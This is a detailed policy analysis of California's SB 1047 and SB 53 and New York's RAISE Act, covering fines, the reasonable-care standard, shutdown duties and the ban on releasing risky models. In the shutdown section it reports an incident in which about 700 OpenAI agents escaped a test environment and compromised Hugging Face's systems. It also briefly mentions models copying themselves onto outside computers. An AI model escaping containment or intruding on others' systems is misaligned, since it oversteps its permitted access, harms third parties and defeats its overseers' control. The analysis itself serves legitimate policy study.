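The most important change was the limit on fines. After August, a company that broke its safety duties could be fined only if the violation caused death, injury, or property damage or theft, or if it posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Calvin said this answered concerns about premature enforcement. Brookings attributes the change to Anthropic and says it "significantly decreases the protective power of SB-1047".

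After the amendments, the attorney general could still ask for a court order over any violation. The new harm condition applied to fines, and an ordinary injury or loss of property was enough to meet it. The same article therefore overstates the change when it says that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The amendments loosened the bill on court orders by removing the July rule that a model must already have caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Calvin noted that California courts issue such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so they would still have been hard to get.

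In one respect, Wiener gave up more than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic was willing to let the state enforce a company's duty to publish and follow a safety plan. Under the amended bill, a company that ignored its own plan could face a court order, but no fine unless harm or an imminent risk resulted.

The amendments also changed the safety standard from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care. The July text required plans and tests that gave reasonable assurance that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and it stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The final standard depends on how a developer behaves rather than on what it can show about its model. A company that ran every test a competent engineer would run but got ambiguous results might have taken reasonable care without being able to give reasonable assurance.

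Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Opponents had gone much further, according to Brookings, claiming that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could be catastrophic, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. Brookings considers this claim a misrepresentation that probably helped get the standard removed. It expected the result to be "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment", the latter because courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

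The four considerations for judging reasonable care were new to this part of the bill, and Anthropic had asked for the first of them. But a version of the bill from before July would have required the Frontier Model Division to use a very similar list when drafting model jury instructions.

The perjury provision had caused the most alarm. The July text required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury and to include an assessment of the harms the model might cause. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that, to its knowledge, no software developer had ever had to swear to the risks of a product before releasing it. Executives would have to guess which remote dangers to mention, and their lawyers would tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates less informative. Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the more extreme claim that developers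 could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

Brookings reports that Wiener answered, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Under California law, a perjury conviction does require that the person knew the statement was false. The amendments replaced the certificate with a signed statement of compliance, backed by the existing civil law on false documents. Because prosecutors rarely charge perjury, the change probably did little to weaken the bill, and it removed one of the opponents' most effective arguments.

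Abolishing the Frontier Model Division probably weakened enforcement more. Anthropic had argued that the office would have no purpose once the state stopped setting standards for safety plans. Andreessen Horowitz objected that it would have unchecked power to change which models the bill covered. The amended bill gave three of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Calvin's account of what survived does not mention the office's task of advising the attorney general on possible violations. The attorney general would have had to find that expertise elsewhere to prove that a company had been careless.

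### The opposition after the amendments

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) called the bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was not certain. Compliance looked feasible, but Anthropic still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and it had doubts about how the audit rules would work. It thought both problems were probably manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

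Amodei also said that if the law required only transparency, companies could publish very weak safety plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He therefore wanted to add "harder incentives", such as stronger liability for catastrophes and the regulation of insurance. He thought more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, between August 2026 and August 2027.

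On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also warned that the bill could slow innovation in California and drive talent away. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any of the bill's provisions and had acknowledged that companies could implement it.

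Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener about SB 1047 on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to because her committee has jurisdiction over AI and the bill had moved faster than she expected. Anthropic conceded in its second letter that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government. But it expected serious misuse to become possible within perhaps one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

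The trade associations did not change their position either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) published a coalition's objections to the amended bill on 23 August. The coalition said the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends fraudulent messages. The example was weak because a phishing campaign would have counted only if it did damage on the scale of the bill's other critical harms.

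The amendments addressed several of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints. They removed the perjury provision and the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion orders. The firm had also pointed out that the bill's cost threshold did not apply to fine-tuned models. Brookings lists this among the misrepresentations, but the July text set only a computing threshold for such models, and the amendments added a $10 million cost threshold.

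Lower fines or a softer standard of care would not have answered other objections to the bill. Andreessen Horowitz argued that it unconstitutionally burdened trade between states and was unnecessary because federal law already punishes people who build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks.

Wiener gave up most of the fines that could apply before harm occurred and gained qualified approval from one large developer. OpenAI and the trade associations stayed opposed, and Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. The concessions may have helped in the Assembly, which passed the bill a week after Anthropic's second letter, but they are poor evidence that weakening a provision is enough to get it enacted.

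### From liability to flat fines

When Wiener announced SB 53's disclosure duties in July 2025, his "No liability" message accurately described the bill. As MultiState explained, SB 53 does not make developers liable for the harms of their models. It contains no duty of reasonable care and no penalty for careless development as such, though a company can face a fine over what it publishes, what it reports and whether it follows its own framework. Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims.

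SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's 2024 proposal than SB 1047 ever was. It gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, does not require identity checks for cloud customers, and largely lets developers decide what their safety plans contain. The final version also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. Anthropic had asked for all of this in July 2024. It endorsed SB 53 even though the bill lacks liability for catastrophes, which the company had called "the core of the proposal".

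This does not show that Anthropic or anyone else asked Wiener to leave liability out. He had already omitted it when he announced the July draft, before the final negotiations with the companies and the governor's office, so he did not trade it away in September 2025. The earlier veto may well have influenced him, but so may the Working Group's June report, which emphasized transparency.

SB 53 brought back fines that can apply before harm occurs, for large developers that do not follow their own frameworks. On this point, the enacted law is stricter than the amended SB 1047.

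The draft of 8 July 2025 let the attorney general seek a civil penalty but did not specify the amount, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. The version printed on 17 July set a maximum of $10 million, and the September amendments cut it to $1 million per violation.

The trade associations still objected to a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, but that sum is a maximum, and a court can impose much less for a minor mistake. Their argument supports a low fine for small errors, but has little bearing on what the state should be able to seek from a company that deliberately ignores its safety framework. The final bill also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That exemption would have answered much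 of the previous year's complaint about perjury.

In New York, Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also removed the attorney general's power to seek court orders. The simplest explanation for the lower fines is that New York took the $1 million figure from SB 53, along with most of the text, and kept the RAISE Act's practice of tripling the fine for repeat violations. Hochul complained that the act was too vague, but that does not explain why the fine for breaking a clear duty should be a tenth as large.

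### What the caps come to

SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later violation at 30%. The other bills set fixed amounts. The table applies each rule to a training run that cost $100 million, the minimum SB 1047 covered for a newly trained model, and to one that cost $1 billion.

| Version | $100 million run: first / repeat | $1 billion run: first / repeat | Fine possible without harm or imminent risk? |
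|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (July 2024) | $10 million / $30 million | $100 million / $300 million | Yes |
| SB 1047 (as passed) | $10 million / $30 million | $100 million / $300 million | No |
| SB 53 (July 2025) | $10 million | $10 million | Yes |
| SB 53 (enacted) | $1 million | $1 million | Yes |
| RAISE (as passed) | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million | Yes |
| RAISE (amended) | $1 million / $3 million | $1 million / $3 million | Yes |

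For a first violation on the smaller run, the maximum penalty under the enacted laws is a tenth of the maximum under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. For the larger run, SB 1047's cap is 100 times that of either enacted law for a first violation, and 100 times New York's and 300 times California's for a repeat violation. SB 53's cap applies to each violation, so a company that broke several rules could owe several million dollars, but it would take 100 violations to reach SB 1047's cap for one first violation on the larger run.

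These sums matter most to a company that has promised to finish certain safety tests and is tempted to release a model without them. A company that barely qualifies as a large frontier developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If releasing the model early is worth more than $1 million, paying the maximum fine for one violation is cheaper than waiting, though the company would still have to consider its reputation and the risk of negligence claims if something went wrong. A $10 million fine under the original RAISE Act would have made early release less attractive. SB 1047 as passed would have allowed a $100 million fine on the larger training run, but only if skipping the tests led to harm or an imminent risk.

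Under SB 1047, a developer would have owed more in damages than in fines after a disaster. If a cyberattack had caused $500 million in damage, the bill's threshold, and a court had held the developer responsible for all of it, the developer would have owed that amount in damages, fifty times the $10 million fine for a model that cost $100 million to train. Under SB 53, the attorney general cannot recover such damages, so victims would have to sue the developer themselves and prove negligence.

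## The duty to be able to shut a model down

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their frontier models. Wiener kept this duty in the bill through the August 2024 amendments, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Wiener did not propose the duty again in SB 53. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required companies only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and the enacted law does not require that disclosure.

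### What a developer had to be able to do

The final text passed by the California Legislature required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a frontier model. The shutdown had to cover training, the model itself, and every derivative that the developer controlled: exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned below the bill's thresholds. Anyone who fine-tuned a model beyond those thresholds became the developer of a new model and took on the duty for it. The bill did not define "promptly" or "controlled", so it was unclear whether a developer controlled a copy that a business partner hosted on its behalf.

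The bill did not specify when a developer had to shut a model down. Each developer had to set out the conditions for a shutdown in its safety plan, and it would have broken the law if it did not follow that plan. A developer could have chosen conditions so extreme that they would never be met, but a court could have counted that against it when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. When shutting a model down, a developer also had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company had come to depend on the model.

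The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that developers could choose the method, which makes the duty less prescriptive than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. A company that sells access to a model running on servers it controls can already do much of what the bill required. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A full shutdown under the bill would also have covered training and the company's internal copies.

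A shutdown switch can be misused. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, an August 2024 blog post in favour of the bill, considers whether a hacker, a foreign government or a panicking executive might trigger one wrongly. It argues that companies can guard the switch and prepare to restart quickly, and that being unable to stop an AI system is much more dangerous. The bill would have reduced this risk of misuse a little, because it also required developers to protect their models against sophisticated attackers.

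### A second switch at the data centre

SB 1047 put a similar duty on companies that operate large computing clusters, including those that rent them to AI developers. It defined a cluster as a set of machines joined by very fast connections, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model.

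Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. Both the developer and the operator could then have stopped a training run, which would have mattered if the developer refused to act or had lost control of its systems. But the bill gave operators no guidance on when to intervene. An earlier version had mentioned a shutdown "in the event of an emergency", but the June 2024 amendments deleted those words.

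An operator without a working shutdown capability would have been easier to fine than a developer without one, because fines on operators did not depend on harm or imminent risk. But those fines were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million for related violations. A $50,000 fine would do little to deter a company renting out enough computing power for a $100 million training run.

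### Models that nobody can recall

Some companies, including Meta, publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. If a developer had to be able to shut down every copy of its model, it could not lawfully publish the weights.

In a public letter in June 2024, Y Combinator called the kill switch a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to GZERO Media. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents feared Meta and similar companies would stop publishing models, leaving startups that could not afford to train their own with nothing to build on. Wiener promised to narrow the duty in response.

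An early text from the California Legislature required developers to be able to shut a model down only until they could reasonably rule out that it had hazardous capabilities. By early June, the definition of shutdown covered only computers that the developer or a cluster operator possessed or controlled. It also excluded models obtained under a standard, non-negotiated licence, as most open releases are. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that these exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and did not go far enough.

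*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, proposed a simpler definition that excluded derivatives beyond the developer's control. The committee explained that a developer could build the switch into the hardware that trains or runs a model, so the models people download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The new definition still listed "a covered model" without limiting this to models the developer controlled, and the final text added that limit. The June amendments broadened the duty in one respect by removing the exemption for models that developers had judged safe.

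On 6 August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the same objection in Fortune (2024), writing that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development". She argued that developers would hesitate to build on downloaded programs if someone might delete them, but by then the bill no longer required anyone to be able to do that. Li's opinion also mattered later, because she became one of the three leaders of Newsom's Working Group.

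Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, replied in the same magazine nine days later (Bengio, 2024). He welcomed the shutdown duty and wrote that it covered only models under the developer's control so that open-source developers could comply. He was right on this narrow legal point, because a company that published its weights could have complied by being able to stop its own training runs and copies.

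Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that build or share open AI software, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that the bill still needed significant improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. But by then the shutdown duty was a poor reason to expect fewer open releases. In her letter for the House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren predicted that companies would publish fewer models because the original developer would be liable if someone misused one. Changing the definition of a shutdown could not have resolved that concern about liability.

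The drafters responded by exempting copies that others had downloaded, which are the hardest to stop. Bengio gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography: "now the model is released and we can never go back". Zvi, who thought the claim that the bill banned open source was false, conceded that the exemption could become a serious problem in practice. It also gave companies a slight incentive to publish their models, since they did not have to be able to shut down the downloaded copies.

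The same gap applies to stolen weights and to a model that copies itself onto outside computers. The bill tried to prevent those situations through its cybersecurity rules and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The duty on cluster operators would also have covered downloaded copies that a customer was running on a large enough rented cluster.

Even when a company controls a system, the ability to shut it down is useful only if someone knows it needs to be shut down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and about 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

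### Shutdown as a court order

The duty to be able to shut a model down was separate from the attorney general's power to ask a court to order a shutdown. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "a court order for a full shutdown" among the bill's remedies. The August amendments removed the explicit mention of such orders.

A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown, because the final text allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". But it no longer explicitly listed shutdown as an option. Anthropic had objected to deletion orders in its letter, but no published account identifies who wanted Wiener to remove shutdown orders.

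The August amendments also made the duty to be able to shut a model down slightly stricter. They changed the definition of a full shutdown from stopping "any" of the listed items to stopping "all" of them. Under the earlier wording, a company might have argued that it needed only to be able to halt training.

This duty would have made court orders more useful, since an order to stop a model achieves little if the company cannot carry it out. Without the duty, a judge might learn only in an emergency that a company cannot comply.

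### From duty to disclosure in SB 53

Wiener's draft of 8 July 2025 required developers to describe how they would respond to a critical safety incident involving a model they controlled, but did not mention shutdown. A week later, he accepted amendments that added a question about it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its hearing analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that a developer would have to disclose in its safety plan whether it could fully shut a model down in a critical incident. Developers that no longer controlled a model because they had published its weights would not have to answer. The committee stressed that the provision was "a disclosure requirement only".

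A company could therefore have answered no and still complied. That answer would have been useful to customers and legislators. A false yes would have been risky because the bill prohibited materially false or misleading statements about how a company managed catastrophic risk.

The committee explained why it exempted open models but not why it preferred disclosure to a duty to be able to shut models down. The open-weight objection cannot be the reason, because the committee had already written an exception for models outside the developer's control, and the same exception would have worked for a mandatory shutdown capability, as it had in SB 1047. Newsom's veto message criticized SB 1047 for covering models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and the long passages quoted in the analysis do not mention shutdown. As with liability, the veto itself or the Working Group's report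 may still have influenced Wiener.

The enacted law also omits the disclosure. As published by the California Legislature, it requires a large frontier developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but it does not list shutdown among the topics the safety framework must cover. A developer may leave shutdown out, but if it describes a shutdown procedure as part of its incident response, it would have to follow that procedure.

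The disclosure requirement had been removed by 5 September 2025, when the Assembly's amendments put the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act into the bill, according to a Senate floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025). No public record shows who asked for its removal or why. Complying would probably have taken little effort, since a developer could have answered the question in a paragraph.

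*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, says that proposals from earlier in the legislative session would have required a kill switch. That describes SB 1047, a bill from the previous session.

Some evidence suggests that a duty to be able to shut a model down would address a real weakness. Perez had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents in which AI systems caused harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where someone could have stopped it but did not, they usually lacked legal authority for most kinds of harm, but for AI agents and physical harm they usually lacked the technical ability. Many of these incidents were far smaller than the disasters SB 1047 addressed, and judging whether someone could have stopped a system involves guesswork, so the figures are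 only a rough guide to what the duty would have achieved.

### No shutdown duty in New York

Neither the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 nor the version Hochul negotiated contains a shutdown duty, so Hochul cannot have removed one. There is no sign of one in the earlier prints either. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with an earlier print of the RAISE Act, it discussed audits, penalties, whistleblowers and incident reports but no shutdown requirement.

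The closest the June 2025 act came to a shutdown duty was the attorney general's power to seek court orders, which Hochul's rewrite removed. A judge could have ordered a company to stop operating a model in breach of the act, but the company would not have had to prepare for such an order. In October 2026, Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of forty AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe and Asia, and wrote that American state laws rely on reporting, assessment and disclosure instead.

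## The ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, as passed by the two legislatures, governed a company's decision to use or release a model. They forbade release if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enacted laws leave that decision to the company and require it to publish information about how it manages the risk.

### The wording in each state

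The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative of it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The text that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The two bans have very similar wording, but the definitions and duties around them differ.

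| | SB 1047 (as passed) | RAISE Act (as passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses outside the ban | Training or testing the model; legal compliance | Training, developing or testing the model; testing other frontier models; legal compliance |
| Attack by a person using the model | Counts if the model materially enabled it | Counts only if it meets a three-part test of the developer's responsibility |
| Cyberattack by a person following the model's instructions | Counts if the instructions were precise | Probably does not count |
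| Harm from information that is public anyway | Does not count | No exclusion |
| Other harms of similar severity | Count | Do not count |
| Safeguards before release | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards | Implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk |

New York's version covered fewer cyberattacks because it had no separate category for them. Apart from weapons of mass destruction, it covered only crimes that a model committed with "no meaningful human intervention". It probably would not have covered a hacker who blacked out a city with a model's help.

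Both bans covered a company's own use of a model, and the exemption for training applied only to training that same model. A company that used a finished model to help build its successor would therefore have had to meet the same standard as for a public release. California's bill didn't cover internal use until late in the process. In the Assembly privacy committee's June 2024 analysis, the ban covered only commercial or public use.

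The final California text also changed the test from whether a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, as in the June version, to whether it "will". A model capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent can enable mass murder even if its safeguards are excellent. The word "will" makes it easier for a court to take those safeguards into account.

Each bill also required developers to put safeguards in place before release. Under SB 1047, developers had to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care both to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. The RAISE Act required safeguards and a similar record of tests. The ban then applied to any remaining risk. A developer could release a model if the safeguards had reduced its risk enough, and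 otherwise had to hold it back.

Unlike SB 1047, the RAISE Act did not qualify its safeguards duty with "reasonable care". A company whose carefully built safeguards turned out to be weak might therefore have broken the RAISE Act's duty but not SB 1047's, though the word "appropriate" would have given a New York court some room to excuse the company.

### How a court would decide what is unreasonable

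Neither bill defined "unreasonable risk". The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls it an extremely common legal standard, meaning a risk that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This definition is circular, but courts have given the phrase some content in negligence cases by considering how likely and how severe the harm would be, what precautions were available and how burdensome they would have been, and what benefits the activity has.

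The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or *B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose releasing a model today carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million. If two more months of safety work would cost $30 million and remove nearly all of the risk, releasing the model today is unreasonable. But if the chance is only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 million, and the safety work would cost far more than it saves.

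Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and nobody can measure the chance of such an attack to within a factor of a hundred. The formula is still useful because it shows what the two sides would argue about. The attorney general would point to the severity of the harm and to skipped precautions that would have been a small burden, such as initially limiting access to a few vetted customers. The company would argue that an attack was very unlikely and that delay would deprive the public of benefits such as faster medical research.

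If a company's own tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and outside testers had defeated the safeguards in an afternoon, a court would not need a precise probability to find the risk unreasonable. Cases with ambiguous test results would be harder to decide, and they may be common.

It is also unclear whether a company that tested carefully but missed a danger would have broken either ban. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that works on data policy, lists New York's ban under the heading "Strict Liability" in its *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). That label is too strong if it means that a developer is liable for any harm, since the ban applied only to unreasonable risks. But neither ban mentioned what the developer knew or should have known. In negligence cases, courts normally judge a risk by what a reasonable person could have known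 at the time, and they would probably have read the bans the same way.

Companies would have first decided for themselves whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. Neither bill required a state official to approve a model, and the Assembly privacy committee stressed that SB 1047 did not create a licensing regime. To enforce the ban, the attorney general would have had to sue. In New York, a company could have been fined for the release itself, while California also required harm or an imminent risk.

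### The abandoned safety determination

SB 1047 originally had a more elaborate design. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 version, sets out the steps:

1. Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after later modifications.
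2. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the bill's other duties.
3. If it could not, it had to put cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety plan in place. It could then train the model, unless an unreasonable risk remained.
4. After training, it tested the model and tried again to make the determination.
5. If it still could not, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, but again only if no unreasonable risk remained.

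A developer that made an honest mistake would still have complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. But it could not have relied on a determination that ignored a danger already identified by the developer of a comparable model or by a recognized testing body.

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this design a "catch-22", arguing that a developer has to train a model to test it but could not train it until it had determined that the model was safe. The Senate committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which required a developer only to assess whether it could determine that the model was safe. A developer that could not determine this could still go ahead with precautions, and the committee expected that to be the case for most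 developers.

The committee was right about the text, but its reply suggests that the first step, which asked all developers to try to vouch for a model before training it, had little purpose if hardly any of them could.

Later amendments renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". According to a marked-up text on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, they also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". The Chamber then repeated its objection almost word for word.

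In June 2024, the Assembly privacy committee responded to industry complaints about the exemption by removing it, which made the bill stricter. In the California Legislature's analysis, the committee agreed that asking developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing. It also reasoned that the bill assumed models above a certain size are inherently risky, so excusing some of them entirely made little sense. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety plan and assess the model's risks.

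The same amendments strengthened the ban. The earlier text required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee found in a dictionary that "refrain" often means resisting a passing impulse, and worried that the bill required developers only to try their best. It replaced the phrase with a plain prohibition. The final bill had no equivalent ban on training, although developers still had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

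### Was the standard too vague?

The Senate Judiciary Committee shared opponents' concern about vagueness. It noted that reasonableness is a common standard in negligence law, but thought the term appeared in so many of the March bill's definitions that the bill might be hard to interpret. The industry coalition wanted California to wait until the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, finished its work on standards. Hochul also complained that the RAISE Act was vague, although the passage lawyers usually quote does not mention the ban.

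Courts can apply the vague standards of negligence law because they usually have plenty of evidence. To decide whether a surgeon was careless, a court can look at the injury and at how thousands of other surgeons do the operation. A court applying the ban before any harm had occurred would have had no injury and little established practice to examine, so it would have had to rely on competing predictions from experts. Any ban based on a general standard has this problem, at least until companies and courts have more experience.

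New York's RAISE Act gave courts less help than California's SB 1047 in deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging a developer's care and told developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from state and federal bodies. A court could have drawn on both. The RAISE Act as passed had no such list and no agency to issue guidance, so Hochul's objection has some merit. But the legislature could have answered it without deleting the ban, either by copying California's list or by treating a company as compliant if it followed a recognized standard.

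Opponents of SB 1047 complained that it was both too vague and too prescriptive, and it is difficult to fix one problem without making the other worse. A more precise ban, such as one that barred companies from releasing any model that scored above a set threshold on a test, would have drawn the usual objection to prescriptive rules.

### Predicting what strangers will do

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said that SB 1047 forced developers to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", including harm caused by other people using their models. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. This objection applies directly to the ban, because a biological weapons attack would most likely involve a person who had decided to carry it out.

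The complaint is an exaggerated description of the bill. The ban covered only unreasonable risks of very large harms, and the final text excluded harms from public information. But it did require companies to estimate how malicious strangers would behave, as any ban that covers misuse must. A legislature could avoid this by covering only what a model does on its own, but the ban would then leave out most attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

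New York's legislature tried to meet the objection with narrower wording. Under an earlier State Senate print of the bill, a developer was responsible for another person's attack if its activities had made the attack "substantially easier or more likely". The text that passed instead required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the attacker's conduct be reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

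The second condition might have left the ban with little effect on misuse. If a hundred million people use a model, a company can foresee that one of them may try to build a weapon with it, but mass murder is not a probable consequence of the release. A court could have read "probable" loosely to avoid this result. SB 1047's phrase "materially enable" did not create this problem. On misuse, then, New York's ban was already much weaker than California's before Hochul had it removed.

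### Delay and open models

A ban of this kind is meant to delay some releases. Opponents' more serious worry was that companies would also hold back safe models because they could not predict which risks a court would find unreasonable. How much delay the ban would add depends on how much testing companies would do anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the company had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. For a company that already does this, the ban would have added delay mainly when the tests found something alarming.

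Models with published weights are a harder case. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this, and anyone can remove the safeguards, so it would have to judge the risk of a release by what the model could do without them.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with very little data. The Assembly privacy committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Yet under SB 1047 the original developer remained responsible for a modified model until someone had fine-tuned it with about 30 per cent of the computing power that defined a frontier model. The committee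 doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety under all fine-tuning below that threshold.

The bans did not require developers to guarantee safety, and a developer could have published the weights of any model that would not have been very dangerous without safeguards. But as models became more capable, the bans would probably have stopped open releases before closed ones. Rewording the bans could have prevented this only by exempting open models, which would have allowed companies to publish the most dangerous models in the form that is hardest to control.

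Read literally, SB 1047's final definition treated a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This was probably a drafting error, since most attackers could afford only cheap modifications. It might not have mattered much, because a developer that released the original model could still have materially enabled the harm.

### Negligence law and the companies' promises

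Supporters of SB 1047 argued that the bill added little to developers' existing duties, because negligence law already required reasonable care. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the rule in California's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

This argument is a good answer to the claim that "unreasonable risk" was an alien concept, but it is much less convincing as an account of what the ban would have done. Negligence law mostly compensates people after an injury. The ban would have made it unlawful to release a dangerous model even if nobody was hurt, and it would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the release. Supporters' regret at losing the ban also suggests that it would have added something to existing law.

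They also argued that the largest companies had already promised to do what the bill required. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that these companies had "committed to implementing similar safeguards".

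That is accurate for the duties to test models and protect them. But none of the commitments that the committee quoted included a promise to withhold a model if the test results were bad. The closest was an agreement that companies should release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. The ban would have gone further by attaching a legal consequence to the test results.

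The Assembly privacy committee argued that the ban was the least Californians should expect from an industry that claimed to have their interests at heart. It said the ban would forbid the use of models "only in extreme cases", where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

### What took the ban's place

Wiener did not include the ban in SB 53, and Hochul negotiated its removal from the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments addressed Hochul's concerns about specificity by matching California's law.

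The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026 counting from Hochul's signature. She signed the rewrite on 27 March. On a literal reading, New York's ban may have been in force for about a week, with its repeal already agreed.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the rewritten act, requires a large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". The developer does not have to reach any particular decision unless its framework commits it to one. For example, a framework could state that the chief executive will read the test results and then decide, and the company would comply as long as the chief executive read them.

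The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Because the report can appear at the same time as the model, a company could disclose an alarming result on the day of release, before anyone outside has had time to respond. The company would break the law by making a materially false or misleading statement about the risk, but not simply by releasing a high-risk model.

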